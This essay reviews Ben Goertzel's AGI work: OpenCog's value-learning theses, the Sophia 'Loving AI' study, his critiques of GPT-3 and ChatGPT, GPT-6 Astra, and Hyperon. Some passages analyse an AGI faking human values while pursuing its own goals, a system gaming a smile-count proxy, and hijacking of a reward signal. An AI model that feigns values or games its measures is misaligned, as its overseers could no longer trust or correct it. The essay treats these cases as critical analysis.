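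Goertzel thought a formula could measure novelty, but that ordinary language would suit most of the goals better because it is ambiguous in much the same way as human values. Teachers would tell the system to treat the wording as a rough guide to concepts that people share, and not to fixate on it. The usual example of such fixation is an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In an earlier post, from 2015, reprinted by the technology-ethics institute IEET, Goertzel quotes Richard Loosemore's answer to this fear. Loosemore argued that an AI that could misread people so badly would have made similar mistakes long before, such as writing a sonnet when someone asked it to stack blocks.

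That is a decent reason to expect a capable AI to know what people mean. But goals written in English would mean very little to a system that had not yet learned English, so teaching would have to supply much of the goals' content as well as the skills to achieve them.

Even a well-understood goal can be too hard to calculate directly. A general formula for novelty might take far too much computing power, so the system would develop rougher measures for particular situations and pursue those instead. Goertzel saw that a bad measure could mislead the system, showing plenty of novelty where there was little while also indicating that finding a better measure would gain nothing.

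He warned that the same could happen with human pleasure. A system that estimated pleasure by counting smiles would learn to produce smiles, and as long as the count stayed high, it would have little reason to check whether people were happy. Requiring it to spend a fixed amount of effort on improving its estimates would not fully solve the problem, because its existing subgoals would influence how it used that effort.

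The Institute's own *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a related failure, in which an agent built to maximise reward hijacks its own reward signal. It sets such agents aside and considers future systems whose goals concern the state of the world. Goertzel's example suggests that the difficulty remains, because a system still has to estimate the state of the world and can get it wrong. His remedy was a rich life among people, with many kinds of shared activity as well as praise and blame. This should help, since someone who lives with people learns that they sometimes smile when they are miserable. But it is not a complete answer, because the system would interpret that experience with the same flawed measures.

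Goertzel was also willing to let the system rewrite its top-level goals, although he and Pitt had recommended stable ones three years earlier. Any initial list would reflect the ignorance of the people who wrote it, and he feared that an advanced mind stuck with primitive goals might become psychologically contorted trying to work around them. He compared it to humans, whose evolved drives for reproduction and status survive in strange forms, including romantic love, birth control, investment banks and Hello Kitty. The comparison supports his point, but it also suggests a risk in teaching goals to an AGI. Birth control lets people satisfy a drive while defeating the purpose it evolved to serve, and an AGI might do something similar with the goals humans gave it.

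### Having values or faking them

The November post applies two theses from the earlier one to OpenCog. One, the Value Learning Thesis, is about a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. People teach it human values consistently and thoroughly, in real situations as well as in the abstract, and it has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet their requests. Goertzel thought such a system would very probably come to act on those values and judge people's actions by them. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version, describes this as adopting the values "in a genuine way".

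The Value Evolution Thesis concerns what happens next. It assumes that the AGI's human values include the belief that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on, and that the AGI improves itself carefully, undoing changes that turn out badly. The range of minds it might become should then closely resemble the range that humans with the same values would reach by improving themselves. Goertzel expected both humans and AGIs to end up with values radically different from today's, and he accepted this because human values would change without AGI too. He also suspected that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on some form of Joy, Growth and Choice, but conceded that this could include value systems abhorrent to modern humans.

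Goertzel predicted that in the nearer term OpenCog would acquire roughly its teachers' values, in a more consistent form. People are prone to wishful thinking, which he described as giving a claim extra credence because its truth would suit one's goals. He expected OpenCog's reasoning to be more strictly probabilistic. People also care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world, and he did not expect OpenCog to share this bias, or much of their loyalty to their own group. Where modern values conflicted with older ones, he expected the modern ones to generally win, partly because OpenCog could more easily see them in the behaviour of the people around it.

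Some of this goes beyond consistency. A parent who puts her own child first is not making a logical mistake, and many people would count that preference among their deepest values. A system that treated it as an error would be choosing between human values. Goertzel recognised that people who preferred the older values would be less happy with the result.

Goertzel acknowledged that the system would favour his own values. He wrote that its goals were "closely matched to my own values", and the value system he predicted was also essentially his own. In a 2002 essay, a "positive" AGI had likewise meant one in accordance with "Ben Goertzel's value system". He defended this by saying that the differences between modern human value systems were tiny compared with the range of possible ones, and might look insignificant to superintelligent descendants. That may be true, but it would not reassure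 a person who had to live with the AGI and disagreed with its values. It also falls short of his and Pitt's proposal to ask people who disagreed.

The main objection to the plan is that an AGI could understand human values without adopting them. It could learn exactly what pleased its teachers and use that knowledge for its own purposes. Goertzel's best reply is that human values are so complex that a learner with limited resources would find it much easier to have them than to fake them, just as a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. He pointed out that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely. He also cited mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. If a mind understands others by reusing the machinery it runs on, sharing their values saves effort.

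This account is plausible for a childlike mind but becomes less so as the mind grows. The thesis assumes that the system has little spare computing power, and a superhuman system might have plenty. OpenCog also has explicit top-level goals, so it could hold an accurate description of human values in the AtomSpace without having them as goals. Goertzel allowed that the thesis might hold better for some designs than for others, and wanted developers to favour the designs where it did. A system can also go wrong without faking anything, as the smile counter does by pursuing a bad measure, and its teachers might not notice as long as smiles and happiness went together.

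### Sophia and the "Loving AI" study

By 2017 Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made Sophia, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Sophia could meet people face to face, as Goertzel's theory required, but its mind was much less capable than the theory assumed. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2017), a journalist asked Sophia how it learned. It replied, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not seem to know how it learned.

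In January 2018 Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, attacked the publicity around the robot Sophia. In a tweet reproduced by The Daily Dot, he said that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic, and suggested calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". According to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, Goertzel responded by criticising Facebook over Russian propaganda. He also said that people enjoyed the robot's company, and that he had never presented its intelligence as anywhere near a human's. The remark about Facebook was irrelevant. The rest was a fair defence of his own statements, but it didn't answer LeCun's complaint about the impression the public got.

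The "Loving AI" project used Sophia to lead people through meditation and similar exercises. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first ten participants, who took part in Hong Kong that September. The experiment eventually included 26 people (Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*). Each talked with Sophia for about 15 minutes, wore a heart monitor, and answered questions about mood and feelings of love before and after the conversation. On average, they reported more loving feelings and a more pleasant mood afterwards. Their heart rates also became more variable, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of lower mental load.

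No comparison group did the same exercises with a person or a recording, so the improvement could have come from the exercises themselves. One incident makes this plausible. During a session, the software stalled and Sophia said nothing for eight minutes. The researchers found the participant sitting serenely with his eyes closed, and the robot had closed its eyes too because it was copying him. He later described a transcendent experience, and one researcher suspected that the malfunction had made it more profound. Goertzel had noted in 2008 that people shared feelings with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist but had essentially no intelligence.

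OpenCog's part in the experiment was small at most. Goertzel and colleagues list it among the sources of the robot's intelligence, but according to the fuller paper, a dialogue engine based on ChatScript, a tool for writing scripted conversations, controlled Sophia's replies and choice of exercises. OpenCog did more in a second experiment, in June 2018, when 35 people talked with a voice alone, an animated face or Sophia. OpenCog's OpenPsi component gave each goal a level of urgency and chose the action that would best satisfy the most urgent goals. This resembles the way CogPrime was meant to choose actions, but the rules were simple, many of the goals were only to move the person through parts of the conversation, and the words and expressions came from a prepared set. A separate neural network read people's faces, and had identified the right emotion about 63 percent of the time in the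 team's tests.

Loving feelings rose again across the whole group, but the improvement in mood was not statistically significant this time. People who only heard the voice changed little. This suggests that seeing a face matters, though the study had only 35 people divided among three conditions.

Both experiments measured what people felt about a robot, whereas Goertzel's theory is about what an AI would come to value. Sophia had little of the empathy he had described ten years earlier. It simulated feelings only by copying expressions, with no sign that it had feelings of its own to reproduce. As for inference, the project plan *Mind-Modeling and Loving AI Development* aimed in 2019 to give OpenCog and Sophia a genuine "model of mind" "for the first time". No OpenCog system could test the theory of values, because the Value Learning Thesis requires a mind that reaches human-level intelligence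 while people teach it, and OpenCog never came close to that level.

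## The case against deep learning and what followed, 2014 to 2026

While Goertzel's team was building OpenCog, large companies began to spend heavily on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. Google bought the London company DeepMind for about $500 million, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk joined a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a computer vision firm. In March 2014 Goertzel called the trend exciting but rejected the idea that these methods had basically solved AI.

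He also noticed that DeepMind had won over the buyers with a program that learned to play simple video games, and Vicarious with one that beat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Somebody else had set both challenges. Three years earlier, he and Wigmore had told AGI developers not to worry much about impressive interim results.

Goertzel acknowledged many of deep learning's strengths. He thought Facebook had more or less solved face recognition by running a standard network on a huge scale. He also suspected that engineers could build a self-driving car from narrow components, without general intelligence. That forecast has held up well, since Waymo now runs driverless taxis on American city streets. He was too pessimistic about machine translation, thinking the methods behind Google Translate might have hit a limit. Six years later he listed translation among the things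 a single language model could do.

He then named four tasks for which the methods of the day were not much use: working as a bicycle messenger on a crowded New York street, writing a newspaper article about a developing situation, learning a new language from real-world experience, and picking out the most meaningful events among the interactions in a large crowded room. An AI model that can search the web can now do much of the newspaper task, at least from other people's reporting. The other three are still largely untested. Driverless taxis show that a machine can cope with traffic, but a messenger also has to find the right door and talk to the receptionist. Today's language models learned their languages from text rather than from the kind of experience he meant.

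In a post of 20 November 2015, Goertzel reviewed TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks that Google had just released. TensorFlow passes large blocks of numbers through a planned sequence of operations. He thought this synchronous style suited deep learning but not a mind with many parts, which have to react to one another's results as they arrive. His robotics team used ROS, a framework in which separate programs run at their own pace and exchange messages. He still wanted deep learning for perception, so he proposed wrapping TensorFlow operations in special Atoms in the AtomSpace, OpenCog's shared memory, which would then both hold facts and connect many small networks.

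The synchronous style proved less limiting than the review suggests. Language models also compute each word in fixed steps, but ordinary software can run several models at once, pass messages between them and call other programs. Engineers can therefore coordinate the parts of a system loosely while each network runs synchronously.

### GPT-3 and the reversed array

By July 2020 much of the excitement was about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training.

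In *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* (2020), Goertzel was impressed that one model could translate, answer questions and write simple code. He wrote that the essential difference from GPT-2 was size, and incorrectly stated that both models had learned from the same dataset of nearly a trillion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on much more text than GPT-2, most of it from a web crawl, so more data as well as more parameters could explain the improvement.

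His main objection was that GPT-3 lacked symbol grounding, which he took here to include connecting any abstraction to its particular cases. His best example came from Kevin Lacker, who had published a set of questions and GPT-3's answers. Lacker asked for a line of Ruby code to reverse an array (an ordered list), and GPT-3 correctly answered "ary.reverse". Lacker then asked it to reverse [1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 4, 2, 77]. The right answer is [77, 2, 4, 10, 6, 5, 3, 1], but GPT-3 gave the eight numbers in the wrong order, as [10, 6, 4, 2, 77, 3, 5, 1].

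Goertzel concluded that GPT-3 had learned how English requests correspond to pieces of code, without an internal model of the list that the code acts on. People usually learn what it means to reverse a list before they learn a command for it. He took the same view of GPT-3's skill with invented words. When told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a good sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. Goertzel thought this was easy for GPT-3 because it treated every word the way it treated "farduddle", as a string of letters that tends to occur near certain other strings.

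The arithmetic evidence is more systematic. Goertzel reported that GPT-3 was reliable with two-digit numbers, usually right with three digits, and right about 20 percent of the time with four or five. The published results were roughly 25 percent for four digits and 10 percent for five, so his figure is a fair average. He found the pattern very strange, because a person who knows how to add can do it with numbers of any length, apart from slips, and a person who doesn't will get nearly everything wrong. GPT-3 also did better with large numbers if they contained commas. When a dollar sign was added too, its results improved for numbers of fewer than six digits and got worse for numbers of more than six.

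Goertzel accepted that GPT-3 was not just repeating sums from its training text. He thought it had learned convoluted procedures for filling the gaps between examples instead of the simple rule behind them. He believed that a system that could not find that rule after so many examples was forming the wrong kind of abstraction, and he called GPT-3 a "dead end" for AGI.

He also argued that the GPT models' scores had risen linearly while the number of parameters rose exponentially, so each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the number of parameters again. He allowed that bigger models might continue to improve on some language tasks, but he believed GPT-3 was already "well past the point of diminishing returns" for fundamental understanding.

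GPT-3's errors showed that it clearly had no dependable method for long sums. But they were evidence about what one model had learned, and Goertzel's conclusion was about what any larger model of that kind could learn. A pupil who gets a fifth of her long sums right may have the wrong method or may be halfway to learning the right one, and her teacher can't tell which from one test. The cost argument has a similar gap, because equal gains in a score need not be equally valuable, and the last few points may make a system reliable enough to use.

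### The verdict on ChatGPT

Goertzel broadened his claim after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2023) wrote that the basic architecture and algorithms of all modern deep networks were "totally incapable of general intelligence at the human level or beyond". In his view, such a network could be part of an AGI, but not its main cognitive part.

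In one of his examples, a friend asked ChatGPT how to manage a project to create a new universe. ChatGPT recommended clear goals, a timeline, a budget and regular team meetings. This advice could apply to almost any project, and the answer didn't acknowledge that the request was outlandish. Goertzel blamed this kind of answer, and ChatGPT's tendency to make things up, on its lack of a coherent inner model of the world that it could manipulate.

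He also used letter puzzles from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. In one, "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver must change "xyz" in the same way. Since no letter follows z, a person might wrap around to the start of the alphabet and answer "xya", or settle for "xyd". GPT-3 answered "xye". Goertzel had not tried the puzzles on ChatGPT but was very confident that it would have the same limitation. A reader, Aurelia Song, then posted a transcript in which ChatGPT first gave z as the last letter. When told this was wrong, its answer was that the pattern breaks because nothing follows z. When pressed to choose anyway, it gave a, which completes "xya", the answer Goertzel had called elegant. Because ChatGPT needed two follow-up prompts, the transcript is weak evidence of understanding, but it still counts against Goertzel's confidence.

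Goertzel anticipated that developers would fix some of these faults. He thought that if they attached a fact-checker and ChatGPT stopped making things up, it would be much more useful but still far below human general intelligence, because it would be rearranging human knowledge instead of forming new knowledge from experience. It might do very well on IQ tests and school exams, but he did not think this would show much, because tests that measure understanding in people might not measure it in a very different kind of mind. This is a fair point about human exams, and it means that the later evidence has to come from other sources.

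He ended with a prediction that by the mid to late 2020s the enthusiasm for language models, and the dismissal of subtler approaches, would look "quaint and ridiculous". The prediction has fared badly in the first half of that period. His own remarks have become warmer, but his verdict has not changed. In October 2024 Goertzel called o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI". In 2025 he praised GPT-5 Pro as "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful in his research, but still denied that it was AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*.

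### GPT-6 Astra and the missing test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that it had arrived. A week later the AGI Society, which runs the annual conference on AGI, published a response. The society's *Leadership & Board* page lists Goertzel as chair, so the society is not neutral, but most of the scores in its response come from OpenAI or from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests.

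The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It compares Astra with a long list of proposals. One is a set of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

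The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of separate systems. That month OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra had only formalised and verified the proof.

This caution is reasonable, but it also applies to Goertzel's 2023 verdict. If there is no accepted test for AGI, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a whole class of systems was totally incapable of it. His more specific claims are easier to check.

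ARC-AGI-3 bears on the claim about inner models. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without verbal instructions, so the AI has to explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This looks very much like the manipulable inner model that Goertzel said such systems lacked. ARC Prize cautions that mastering the test would not prove AGI, and the environments are much simpler than a city street.

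Goertzel's claim about arithmetic has also held up poorly. He said in 2020 that recognising surface patterns in text would not work for mathematics beyond the most trivial level. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The problems are original and mostly unpublished, so Astra is unlikely to have copied the answers from its training text. Goertzel had inferred the lack of abstraction from the mistakes, so his inference is much weaker when the mistakes disappear, though one could still argue that Astra interpolates between examples in some more elaborate way.

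In 2020 he also thought, correctly, that most jobs involving language were far beyond GPT-3. The AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests carrying out tasks on a computer, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. Neither test amounts to a whole job, and Astra fell well short of a full score on both. Companies were also spending far more on computing, so the scores do not show that progress became cheap. But one would not expect these scores from a technology that could gain no more understanding after 2020.

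Goertzel has used Astra himself, and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that it did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. In the first remark he concedes more than he may have intended, because human-level AGI does not have to outdo a professional mathematician. A system that could do everything he can would already meet the usual definition. His case therefore rests on how these systems remember and learn, and on their lack of creativity, which is his impression and for which he offers no test.

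### Did the added parts make the difference?

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, Goertzel gave the best reply to this evidence. The systems people now use combine language models with other software. For mathematics and programming, developers put the model in a loop with a program that checks proofs or runs code, and he said that this program provides the grounding in reality that the model lacks. Developers also attach external memory. When Anthropic accidentally released about 600,000 lines of the software around its programming agent, Claude Code, he saw in it a great deal of "neural-symbolic hackery", meaning neural networks combined with explicit rules and programs.

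Developers have also changed the training by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. The models therefore no longer learn only by predicting text. On this view, Goertzel was right that scaling up GPT-3 would not be enough, and the industry quietly adopted systems with several parts.

The reply does support a narrower claim, that a model trained only to predict text, with no tools or further training, might never have reached the results of 2026. Nobody is likely to test this, because the leading developers have stopped building such systems. The reply also fits his general view that different methods work better together. The ARC-AGI-3 scores offer some support, because memory is one of the weaknesses he lists, and preserving Astra's reasoning between requests raised its score by 37 points.

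The use of other components alongside neural networks doesn't justify the "dead end" claim, or the 2023 claim that a deep network could not be the main cognitive part. A proof checker depends on something else to come up with the proofs it checks. In Claude Code and similar agents, the language model interprets the request, chooses the next step, writes the code and decides what to do when the code fails. The reasoning that ARC Prize preserved between requests was Astra's own, and the model scored 62.7 percent even without it. Reinforcement learning changes what a network learns, but the network remains the central part of the system. Goertzel had wanted a reasoning system that used neural networks as helpers, whereas the successful systems are built around a neural network that uses other components as helpers.

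Goertzel's strongest remaining objection concerns continual learning. Developers train a model, freeze its parameters and release it, whereas a brain keeps learning as it thinks. If a network simply keeps training on new material, it tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goertzel told Shapira that more computing power alone would not solve this. External notes help, but he regards them as a workaround.

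Astra can evidently learn the rules of a new game within a session. This differs from how a person learns over a year in a job, accumulating skills they don't have to look up. Whether notes and long sessions can substitute for that kind of learning is a better question than whether a network can reverse a list, and it is still open.

### Hyperon

Goertzel's own answer is Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* describes as a mostly new design and rewrite of OpenCog based on similar cognitive principles. The rebuild was meant to let the software run at a much larger scale and make it easier to program, so it changed the engineering more than the theory of mind.

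OpenCog could already store some programs as Atoms. Hyperon makes this the basis of its programming language, MeTTa, in which a program consists largely of equations that define which expressions can replace others. Suppose one equation allows "grandparent of x" to be replaced with "parent of parent of x", and the AtomSpace also records that Ann's parent is Bea and Bea's parent is Carl. To identify Ann's grandparent, the system finds the matching equation, replaces "grandparent of Ann" with "parent of parent of Ann", and looks up Bea, then Carl.

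The equations are in the same AtomSpace as the facts, so a MeTTa program can search for equations, add new ones or replace old ones, including its own. This suits Goertzel's old hope of a mind that finds patterns in its own activity, because the system can reason about its own methods and improve them. However, a bad change can damage the parts of the system needed to detect the mistake.

Language models have a subordinate role in Hyperon. In 2023 Goertzel described them as "lobes" for recognising and combining patterns within a broader framework. By 2026 he was calling them an amazing "knowledge oracle" that could plug into the system's main cognitive loop. For example, the loop might query a language model for possible explanations of an event, then use explicit reasoning to weigh them and store the best in the AtomSpace for later use.

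Work by other researchers gives some support to the general idea of a hybrid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger present a solver for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, that uses no neural network and, like MOSES, evolves small programs. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

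The low cost supports Goertzel's 2020 complaint that the field was neglecting compact methods that researchers outside a few rich companies could pursue. Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000. But two solvers can do better together simply because they fail on different puzzles, whereas cognitive synergy requires one to help the other partway through a problem.

Goertzel conceded in 2023 that systems like Hyperon had so far produced less exciting results than deep networks, but his forecasts are as bold as ever. He told Shapira that he expected human-level AGI around 2029, possibly as early as 2027 or as late as 2032, and that he thought he could get there before the big companies and the Chinese government. In another 2026 post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he announced a "post-LLM" moment and a window of 12 to 18 months for the network of people and companies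 that would deploy the first human-level AGI.

When Shapira brought up Goertzel's old ten-year forecast, Goertzel answered that humanity had not really tried then but was trying now, with trillion-dollar companies working on AGI. That is true, and it makes the forecast look less foolish. But by his own account those companies began trying because of ChatGPT, and they have put most of their money into the kind of system he had called a dead end.

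He also said that his team and others had long ago prototyped the pieces that language models lack, and that the main job left was to integrate them in the right way. He had been in much the same position with Novamente in 2006. Language models give Hyperon a far more capable component than any he had then. They also raise the standard it has to meet, because a useful test would now compare Hyperon with the same language model equipped with an ordinary memory and a code interpreter, on tasks new to both.
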